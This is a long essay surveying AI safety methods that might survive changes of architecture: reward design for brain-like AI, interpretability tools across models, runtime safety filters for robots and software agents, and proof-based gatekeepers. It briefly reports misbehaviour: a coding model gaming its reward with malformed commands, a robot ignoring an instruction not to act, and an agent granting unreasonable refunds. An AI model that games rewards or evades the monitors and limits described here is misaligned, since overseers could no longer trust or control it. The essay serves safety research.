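In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The brain learns how the world works, uses that knowledge to plan, and has a built-in reward function that gives pain a low score and eating when hungry a high one. Programmers who built AI on this pattern would have to write a reward function themselves.

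Byrnes thinks all of a brain-like AI's motives would ultimately come from its reward function. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to care about justice. With the wrong reward function, a brain-like AI would similarly be indifferent to human welfare. Nobody knows what the right reward function would be, so Byrnes makes reward design a research priority.

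On this view, the good behaviour of language models gives little reassurance about other kinds of AI. Byrnes says language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which helps them interpret instructions as people normally mean them but limits how far they can go beyond human knowledge. A system that learns from reward learns whatever behaviour scores well, including exploiting loopholes. In practice the difference is smaller, because developers also train language models with rewards. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to issue malformed commands to avoid a penalty, so some lessons about bad rewards should apply to both kinds of system.

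Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also starts from the brain but puts more weight on lifelong learning. An agent in a changing world must keep learning, and this could eventually erase the "factory settings" that make it behave well. Minai concludes that developers can at best achieve behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. That may be enough for a waiter robot, but it is a weak standard where failures could cause severe harm. If a system makes a million decisions a day and 99.999 per cent are acceptable, it will make about ten unacceptable decisions a day.

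Part of the disagreement is about timing. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan mainly for the years up to 2030, whereas Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years and admits it could come sooner or later. Reward design could therefore be neglected today even if Shah and colleagues are right about the next few years.

### Can a model learn without limit in its context window?

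The case for a different kind of AI is much weaker if a language model with frozen weights can learn anything it needs from text. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that it can't. He thinks language models sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would not develop new sciences, as human geniuses would, however long the models' context windows were.

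Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts several textbooks on it in the context window. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at difficult problems the books don't solve. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and the model has a limited number of layers in which to work through such a chain. A student who reads for weeks changes the connections in her brain, so a sentence that meant nothing at first becomes easy. The model's weights stay the same, and it has to process the text again for every token it writes.

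Critics reply that once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it could write notes that its early layers can absorb quickly, leaving the later layers free for eigenvectors. Byrnes answers that these notes would be just another textbook. But training might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own layers well, and automating AI research may not require any idea as deep as linear algebra. The dispute depends on whether any text could explain such a subject within one pass through the network, and Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

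Byrnes makes a related argument about a network that learns to imitate a game-playing program while the program improves over a million updates. After its weights are frozen, the network may play as well as the program did, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving as the program would, because it would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations. Several papers report networks that learned how to learn in this way. Byrnes objects that these networks may only have copied strategies that the programs they imitated found later in training, and he asks for a case where a network outperforms everything it was shown.

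Another reply attributes the limit to the architecture rather than to imitation. A standard network with 100 layers can perform only roughly 100 learning steps in one pass, but a network that carries a large internal state forward has no such limit. Byrnes accepts this in principle but doubts that training would ever produce such a learner. If the critics are right, latent reasoning or a vector memory could overcome Byrnes's objection, but would leave less for a monitor to read.

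Useful learning may require much less than the ability to invent a new science. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 10 million tokens can hold about six hours of computer work recorded as screenshots, and 10 billion can hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better use of stored notes will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Both sides could be right, because learning an office job is much easier than inventing linear algebra. Many commercial systems could then keep their weights frozen for years, although their memories would still need testing.

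### Do interpretability tools work on other designs?

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which can look back over the whole text for each new token. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of fixed size. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability tools developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, which also keeps a running summary.

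The tuned lens, which reads a model's developing guess at the next token from its middle layers, worked on both. Linear probes also worked on Mamba. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared, and probes trained only on prompts without Bob still identified the correct answer. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to encourage a behaviour, was somewhat weaker. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in a similar transformer, and had little or no effect on refusal in either. The models were small, with at most 7 billion weights.

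Robots are a harder test for probes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models (VLAs) in more than 420,000 runs, mostly in simulation. Probes identified the type of instruction each model had received more than 99 per cent of the time, but their readings were a poor guide to what the robot would do. The models often did not act on this information when the scene itself suggested a task. When one model, π0.5, was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

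Sparse autoencoders depended more on the design. Grant and colleagues replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether the robot could still do its tasks. They either reconstructed each position in the planned movement separately or used an average over all of them:

| Model | Tasks completed, separate positions | Tasks completed, average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
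| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

No single setting suited all five models. For π0.5, the averaged reconstruction captured more than 95 per cent of the variation in what it was trained to rebuild, so an engineer looking only at that score would have rated it excellent. Inserting the reconstruction in a different way removed the problem for OpenVLA-OFT, which suggests that engineers can adapt the tool but have to check it on a working robot each time.

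Smaller design changes also cause problems for interpretability methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss mixture-of-experts models, which are now common and activate only some parts of the network for each input. Researchers often change an activation to see what it affects, but in these models the change can also alter which parts run next, making the effect hard to trace. Methods for studying the next token don't apply directly to diffusion models.

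Brain-like AI would add problems that better tools might not solve. Byrnes points out that such a system could have millions of learned concepts, some perhaps very hard to describe, and would keep changing them. A company that kept pausing its system to inspect it could lose to a competitor that didn't.

### Do different models learn the same things?

Tools would transfer more easily if different systems represented the world in similar ways. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models use similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They find more support for the weak version. A translator built for one model would work on another only if something close to strong universality held.

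*Towards Universality* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer and found many similar features. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj et al., 2026) reports that 99.98 per cent of the features in a small Mamba model had a strongly aligned partner in a small transformer, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. The study scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was. It counted a score of 0.35 as strong alignment, and the best pair scored only 0.41. When two equally common features score 0.35, each is active on only about half of the tokens where the other is. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, and the study has no random baseline to rule out chance matches.

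Larger comparisons look at how models arrange their inputs. Researchers take an input, find its ten nearest neighbours in each of two models, and count how many the models share. With 1,000 inputs, chance would give an overlap of about 1 per cent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that similar neighbourhoods persisted after a correction for network size, but similarity across the whole arrangement mostly disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the correction itself can remove this similarity, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that models agreed on which inputs are related, both within neighbourhoods and across the whole arrangement, but agreed much less on exact distances.

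If two models place the same inputs near each other, requests for poison that are close together in one model will probably be close together in the other. Researchers could then reuse their labelled examples, but they would need to train a new probe on them instead of copying the old one. These studies compared models trained on text, images and video, so they are weak evidence about a system that learns mainly from its own rewards.

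### Methods ranked by their dependence on a system's internals

The table starts with the methods that depend least on how a system works inside:

| Method | What it needs | After a change of design |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Control over every route to an action | Keep, with limits for new kinds of action |
| Monitoring of actions | Actions that a monitor can observe and interpret | Keep, with a monitor suited to the new actions |
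| Behavioural tests | A copy that behaves as the system in use will | Keep the design and replace the test material |
| Experiments with planted flaws | A way to train the system | Repeat, since the results may differ |
| Preference training | Adjustable weights and outputs that someone can judge | Repeat, and check that it lasts |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in words that reflects the computation | May be impossible |
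| Probes and steering | Access to activations, and labelled examples | Rebuild for each model |
| Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | Activations, and settings suited to the architecture | Rebuild and check in use |
| Guarantees about particular weights | The exact weights and a network simple enough to analyse | Start again |

Limits on actions would carry over best, because an unauthorised payment is the same whatever kind of AI proposes it. Behavioural tests would carry over less well because they also assume that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. Preference training ranks in the middle because it changes the weights but doesn't require anyone to understand them. It is debatable where written reasoning ranks. Researchers can read it without access to activations, but a change of design can remove it completely, while a probe that reads activations can often be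 rebuilt for the new design.

This order reflects how likely each method is to survive a change of architecture, and a method near the bottom may still be the only one that detects a certain danger. Barez and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations revealed planted deceptive behaviour that standard tests missed. They also cite a study in which tools for reading activations predicted models' behaviour in altered situations no better than transcripts alone did. If researchers keep their labelled examples and their procedures for planting flaws, they could rebuild these tools for a new design and test whether the tools still work.

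## Can limits be enforced at the point of action, whatever produces the action?

Limiting an AI's actions is the safety method that depends least on how the AI works inside. It comes from control engineers who wanted to run software they could not fully verify on machines that can kill people. In their approach, called runtime assurance, a simple, checked component watches a complex controller and overrides it when the machine nears a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when the controller changes, because the proof covers only the simple component and the machine it protects.

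### A switch between two controllers

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described the original design, called Simplex, in 1995. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, does the job well, but nobody has verified it. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers verify it thoroughly. A monitor selects which of the two controls the machine.

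In a basic version, the monitor predicts what state each command from the primary controller would put the machine in. If the backup controller could keep the machine safe from that state onward, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it still can. The machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and every step either leads to another such state or hands control to the backup. So as long as the predictions are right, no command from the primary controller can cause a crash.

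In some designs, even the backup can be unverified. A second neural network may propose escape routes, as long as the monitor simulates each one before relying on it. If the network finds no new route, the machine follows the last one that passed the simulation.

American F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It repeatedly predicts where one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, would take the aircraft. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over when the path comes too close to the ground, so it needs no model of the pilot's brain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when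 the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

Before Auto GCAS, F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it can prevent 98 per cent of fatal crashes of this type. The saves are good evidence that the system works, but confirming the 98 per cent figure would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

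The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, engineers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. They then designed it to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when a sensor it needs has failed, so the guarantee doesn't cover those situations.

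### Why a system that starts safe stays safe

A car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The safe set therefore has to exclude states like this one and contain only those from which some available action can still prevent harm.

Engineers often describe the safe set with a function *h* of the system's state, such as its position and speed. The function is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. They then require every action to satisfy the control barrier condition:

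d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive constant. The condition lets the system approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly as *h* gets smaller. At the edge, where *h* is zero, *h* must not decrease.

To see why this is enough, multiply *h* by e^(α*t*). The product changes at the rate e^(α*t*)(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, *h*(0), and dividing by e^(α*t*) gives

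*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) e^(−α*t*)

If the system starts inside the safe set, *h*(0) is zero or positive, so *h*(*t*) can never become negative. This holds however the controller chooses its actions, as long as they satisfy the condition. An action that does so must be available everywhere in the safe set, and finding a large safe set where this is true is usually the hardest part.

In practice, a safety filter enforces the condition. If the controller's command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged; otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that does.

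### A worked example

A robot moves towards an obstacle at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres

If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds after the sensors detect the obstacle, the robot travels another 0.15 metres before it starts to slow down. If the sensors can overestimate the distance by up to 0.2 metres, the robot has to start braking when they show 0.725 metres. None of these figures depends on whether a language model, a silent planner or a spiking network is driving the robot. A slow AI doesn't add to the delay, because the monitor doesn't wait for it.

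A Simplex monitor would let the robot continue at full speed to 0.725 metres and then brake as hard as possible. A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A simple version adds the delay and the sensing error into a fixed margin of 0.35 metres, so that

*h* = *d* − 0.35 − *v*²/6

where *d* is the measured distance and *v* is the speed. If *u* is the robot's acceleration, *h* changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *u*/3), and the barrier condition becomes

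*u* ≤ 3(α*h*/*v* − 1)

With α set to 2 per second, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second may hold its speed at 1.475 metres from the obstacle. At 1.225 metres it must brake at 1 metre per second squared, and at 0.725 metres it must brake at its maximum of 3 metres per second squared. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one permitted command.

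Switching can make the machine chatter, flicking rapidly between its two controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters avoid this. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead list chatter as a disadvantage of filters, so whether they cause it probably depends on the details. Their Simplex design chooses among several backup controllers according to the situation, which gives the unverified controller more room to operate. The design kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the unverified controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

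### Where the guarantee ends

The 0.725 metres protects people only if the camera detects the obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend trusting AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. They concede that many guards would themselves need AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road. The guarantee would then depend on a learned component again, though not the one that drives the car. They suggest reducing this dependence by using several different detectors and narrowly defining the operating conditions. Some limits avoid the problem. A cap on the speed of a robot's arm, for instance, needs only the sensors in the arm's joints.

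The model of the robot's physics can also be wrong. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.9125 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 0.725 metres, it could hit the obstacle at 0.87 metres per second, more than half its original speed. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst floor the robot will meet and keeping the longer distance everywhere. They also have to allow for the worst case with moving obstacles. The robot takes 0.6 seconds to react and stop on a dry floor, and a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers another 0.6 metres in that time.

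All of this assumes that stopping is safe. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil can leave the oil above someone. The backup controller then needs to bring the machine to some other safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane that circles in clear airspace and a spacecraft that enters an orbit at a safe distance from its neighbour, with enough fuel left to get there. A drone would need a landing site within range of its remaining charge. The robot arm might need a heatproof surface that it can reach without carrying the pan over anyone. The robot should confirm that such a surface is available before it picks up the pan, because afterwards there may be no safe action left for a filter to choose.

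Limits can also conflict. An aircraft about to hit the ground may be able to avoid it only by leaving its permitted airspace. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system deals with the most critical danger first and may violate the other limit. Two filters, each proved correct on its own, may therefore not provide both guarantees when combined.

Finally, a filter can enforce only limits that someone can state in terms of what the robot can measure, so it can't correct most of the unsafe decisions VLAs make.

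### Filters around vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to a VLA without retraining it. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model identifies the object in the scene most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera images, and the software uses depth measurements to enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The robot's hand is enclosed in another. The filter then adjusts the VLA's commands to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

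Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never touch the obstacle, assuming that the system identifies the right object and that each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, later ran an adapted version of AEGIS on Hu and colleagues' simulated scenes, and collisions fell from 83.4 to 30.8 per cent of runs. This is a large improvement, but the theorem provides little assurance against collisions when its assumptions fail this often.

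Agarwal's filter protects the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, and it tracks moving obstacles. Agarwal tested it around the VLA π0.5 in six conditions, five with a moving obstacle. A run counted as a collision if the obstacle shifted more than a millimetre from where it should have been. The table also gives the share of runs in which the simulator recorded the robot touching the obstacle. OSCBF is an earlier filter that adjusts the forces in the robot's joints.

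| Filter | Collision | Collision with recorded contact | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 31.9% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

A real robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with Agarwal's filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds per command on an ordinary processor, whereas each call to the VLA takes 177 milliseconds on a faster chip in the same computer. A robot can therefore run the filter on board.

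Better perception would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In tests where the obstacle moved 30 centimetres away, the filter's collision rate was 22.4 per cent, and giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only to 18.4 per cent. One possible reason is that the filter only approximates how the arm's joints will move. It also leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. When no command satisfies all the limits, the software carries out the VLA's original command, whereas a Simplex system would switch to a verified backup. Agarwal therefore presents the results as measurements, not as a guarantee.

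Averages also obscure a more troubling failure, which occurred in 6 of 624 runs. The vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object while working correctly by its own measurements.

How much the filter reduces performance depends on the task. Task completion hardly changed in the table, but in scenes with a stationary obstacle, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle and then failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent when the filter guarded the whole lower arm. A VLA plans several movements at once and gets no information about the filter's changes to them until its next call, so the robot may make the remaining movements from a position that wasn't in the plan.

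Some filters depend partly on the AI's internal design. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reads one attention head inside the VLA it guards. Attention heads are components that transformers use to relate parts of their input to each other. The method works unchanged on different VLAs that have attention heads, but it would not work on a new architecture without them.

### Filters that learn what is dangerous

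A bottle can be modelled as an ellipsoid, but nobody has a simple formula for when coffee will spill from a cup. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the safe set in latent space, the compressed internal vectors of a world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses vectors of 544 numbers and a classifier that marks those representing a failure, such as a spill. Another network, trained on the world model's predictions, learns how close each state is to a failure that no action could prevent. A backup policy learns to steer away from such states. This resembles Simplex, except that every part engineers would normally verify is a neural network.

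The world model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the model, outside the range of its training data, predicted that the robot would jump from a failure straight back to a safe state. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the robot go ahead.

The compression can also discard information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish two situations only if their vectors differ. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same vector, the filter has to treat both as full, which makes the robot needlessly slow with the empty cup, or both as empty, which lets it spill the full one.

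Learned filters are more flexible. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can show a robot a picture of what to avoid while the robot is in use. The filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) take a sentence instead. They reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on two tasks, grabbing an object and wiping a surface, when the filters worked from camera images rather than exact positions. Such filters may prevent many accidents that ellipsoids can't describe, but engineers have to test them like any other neural network and repeat the tests whenever the world model changes. A proof based on a world model would also have to be rechecked whenever that model changed.

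### Limits on software agents

Runtime assurance also suits an AI agent that works entirely on a computer, and some parts of it are easier there. A payment program can read the exact balance without sensor error, and many operations can be undone completely.

The distinction between a state that is harmless so far and one that is safe still matters. Suppose an agent may spend £1,000 a month. It has paid £600 and placed orders for another £350 that the suppliers haven't yet charged. A check that counts only completed payments would allow a further order of £100. A check that also counts the outstanding orders would block it, because only £50 is left. The outstanding orders are like the robot's braking distance, because the agent can no longer avoid paying for them.

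Nowaczyk puts a gateway between the model and its tools. The gateway accepts a request only if it fits a fixed format and its values are within set limits. Each tool has only the permissions it needs, so a tool for reading records can't change them. Every request carries a unique code, which prevents the agent from paying twice if it repeats a request after a network error. Where possible, the gateway groups changes so that either all or none take effect. Otherwise, it prepares a compensating action, such as a refund. A budget also limits how long the agent can run.

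Sending an email and deleting the only copy of a file are harder to compensate for, so the gateway has to check these actions before they run. It can simulate the action, confirm that its preconditions hold or ask a person to approve it. An operator can also make some of these actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. People then have fewer actions to approve, which should reduce approval fatigue.

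Permissions should also stay fixed while the agent learns. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for robots, and it applies equally well to software. The operator writes a contract that states what the agent may do, which robot bodies it may control and who can change these rules. The agent can then learn freely, but a monitor outside the neural network works out what each proposed action would read, change or spend, and allows the action only if the contract permits those effects. The agent can't widen the contract, because any extension needs the operator's cryptographic signature.

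For example, a robot may learn from experience that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip objects lower down. If this lesson is later stored in its memory as a general rule to ignore grip limits when uncertain, the monitor will still enforce the limits. The simulated service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds could still have learned to do so under such a contract, but a fixed cap on refunds would have limited the cost.

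Qin and colleagues argue that training can't enforce these limits. When they taught agents a specific rule about what to refuse, the agents became more cautious in general instead of learning the rule. Their alternative relies on a monitor, and its guarantee holds only if the monitor identifies every effect correctly. They say this remains unsolved for open-ended actions, and they have tested their method of tracing effects only in a software testbed they built.

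How hard it is to check an action's effects depends on the agent's tools. A payment has an amount and a recipient, which a short program can check. If the agent may run any program it writes, the monitor would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, and no general method can do that. An operator who wants a strong guarantee therefore has to give the agent narrow tools and accept that it will be less useful.

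Even narrow permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read customer records and send emails can leak the records without taking any forbidden action. The operator could forbid it to email anyone outside the company once it has read a confidential file. This would prevent the leak by email, but also block every legitimate reply to a customer that draws on the customer's own record.

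## Can a proof of safety be independent of the architecture?

An operator who wants an AI agent to write whole programs, instead of using a few narrow tools, can require it to submit a proof of safety with each program. The computer runs the program only if a small checker finds the proof valid. Because the proof is about the program, it holds whether a language model, a spiking network or a person wrote the program. But the proof is only as reliable as its description of the world and its definition of harm.

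### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems around such proofs. Their design has three parts. A world model predicts what each of the AI's outputs would lead to. A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. None of the AI's outputs takes effect without the verifier's approval.

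Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the steps on their scales:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
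| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Checking an AI's outputs avoids the need for a proof about the AI itself, which would have to deal with everything that goes into its choices. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues think it may similarly be easier to write a readable model of the world than to make a capable AI readable, though they say only experience in each field can settle this. Checking outputs also lets a developer who changes the architecture keep the same world model, specification and verifier.

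### From a specification to a checked plan

Suppose an AI schedules the pump for a water tank that supplies some houses. The tank now holds 500 litres. In the world model, the pump adds 50 litres a minute when it is on, and the households together use between 15 and 25 litres a minute. The model allows the rate of use to vary within that range at any time. The specification requires the level to stay between 200 and 900 litres for the next 30 minutes.

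The AI first proposes to run the pump for 13 minutes and then leave it off for 17. If the households use 20 litres a minute, which is the average, the level peaks at 890 litres, so the plan would pass a test at that rate. If they use only 15, the level reaches 955 litres, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample.

The AI then proposes 10 minutes on and 20 minutes off. While the pump is on, the level rises by 25 to 35 litres a minute, so after 10 minutes it is between 750 and 850 litres. It then falls by 15 to 25 litres a minute and ends between 250 and 550 litres. Because the level only rises in the first phase and only falls in the second, it can't go outside the limits at any time in between. The two ranges are the proof, and checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic, regardless of how the AI found the plan.

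Before the half hour is up, the AI must submit a new plan based on the level at that time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving outputs for limited periods in this way, and switching to a safe mode if no new output is approved in time. Short periods also make the proofs easier.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A pump schedule is a short list of times, and a verifier can always work out whether it is safe in this model. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

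To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. Take any program P that deletes nothing, and write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

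The theorem applies to a checker that must correctly answer yes or no for every program. A verifier that accepts only programs with valid proofs doesn't have to do that, because it can reject a program without deciding whether it is safe. Checking a proof always finishes, because the verifier only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

The drawback is that the verifier will reject some safe programs, either because the AI didn't find a proof or because none exists. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and delete a file if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, but the AI would have to prove the conjecture to get the program approved. In practice, an AI can often avoid this problem by writing programs that are easy to reason about, such as programs whose loops stop after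 a fixed number of iterations.

The operator doesn't need to trust whatever found the proof, because a proof checker can verify it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to examine thoroughly.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to develop AI that produces verified solutions and test it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

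In November 2025 ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The agency later cancelled a second round of applications to physical systems. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers no protection against someone who downloads a model and runs it without one.

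In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its current director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme concentrates on using AI to prove that ordinary software is secure. This helps when architectures change, because software without a certain flaw resists attacks on that flaw by any kind of AI.

By early December, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week rounds. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. A successful attack would be especially informative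 because, if the proof is valid, the fault must lie in the specification or an assumption.

The programme page lists no results from these rounds yet. ARIA describes there an earlier project on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA also lists 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August. They are meant to produce a single definition of the languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. This is groundwork, and none of it demonstrates an AI running a physical system under a proved guarantee.

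The best demonstration involves no AI. Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, says expert attackers could not break the software.

### What machine-written proofs change

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to ARIA's call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or about one and a half lines per person per working day.

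AI has made proofs much easier to find. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three programming languages designed for proofs. Off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Since then, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). CompCert, a verified compiler, needed six person-years for about 100,000 lines of proof. At that rate, 17 million lines would take about a thousand person-years, but machine-written proofs can be long-winded, so the comparison probably overstates how much work the AI saved.

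The Riemann hypothesis suits this method unusually well. Its statement dates from 1859, is short, and requires no model of the physical world, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A reader who trusts the proof checker has to understand the statement and its definitions but can ignore the 17 million lines.

Software can be hard to specify completely. Ammann's letter describes how the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression program. The organisation then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it. To exclude that program, someone has to notice the gap and add a requirement about file size.

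The specification and the world model are therefore now the main obstacle in many cases, and they were always the harder part for physical systems. Ammann accepts this in the plan, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs get easier. Ammann's letter says that getting these right "remains genuinely hard".

AI can help here too, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different answers. But a person still has to decide which answer is right, and people tire of reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Specifications can also be very long. According to ARIA's call, the manuals that define how processors behave run to hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that people notice only when two chips behave differently.

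### How good do the model and the specification have to be?

Critics argue that the physical world is too complex to model exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model doesn't need to be exact if it includes its own uncertainty, as the water tank's does. Engineers have long worked this way. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

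But allowing for more uncertainty makes useful plans harder to approve. If the households could use anything from 0 to 60 litres a minute, the range of possible levels would grow by 60 litres every minute. After 12 minutes it would be wider than the permitted band, so no half-hour plan could pass.

An engineer can instead accept a small chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that passes will meet its specification over *n* steps with probability at least

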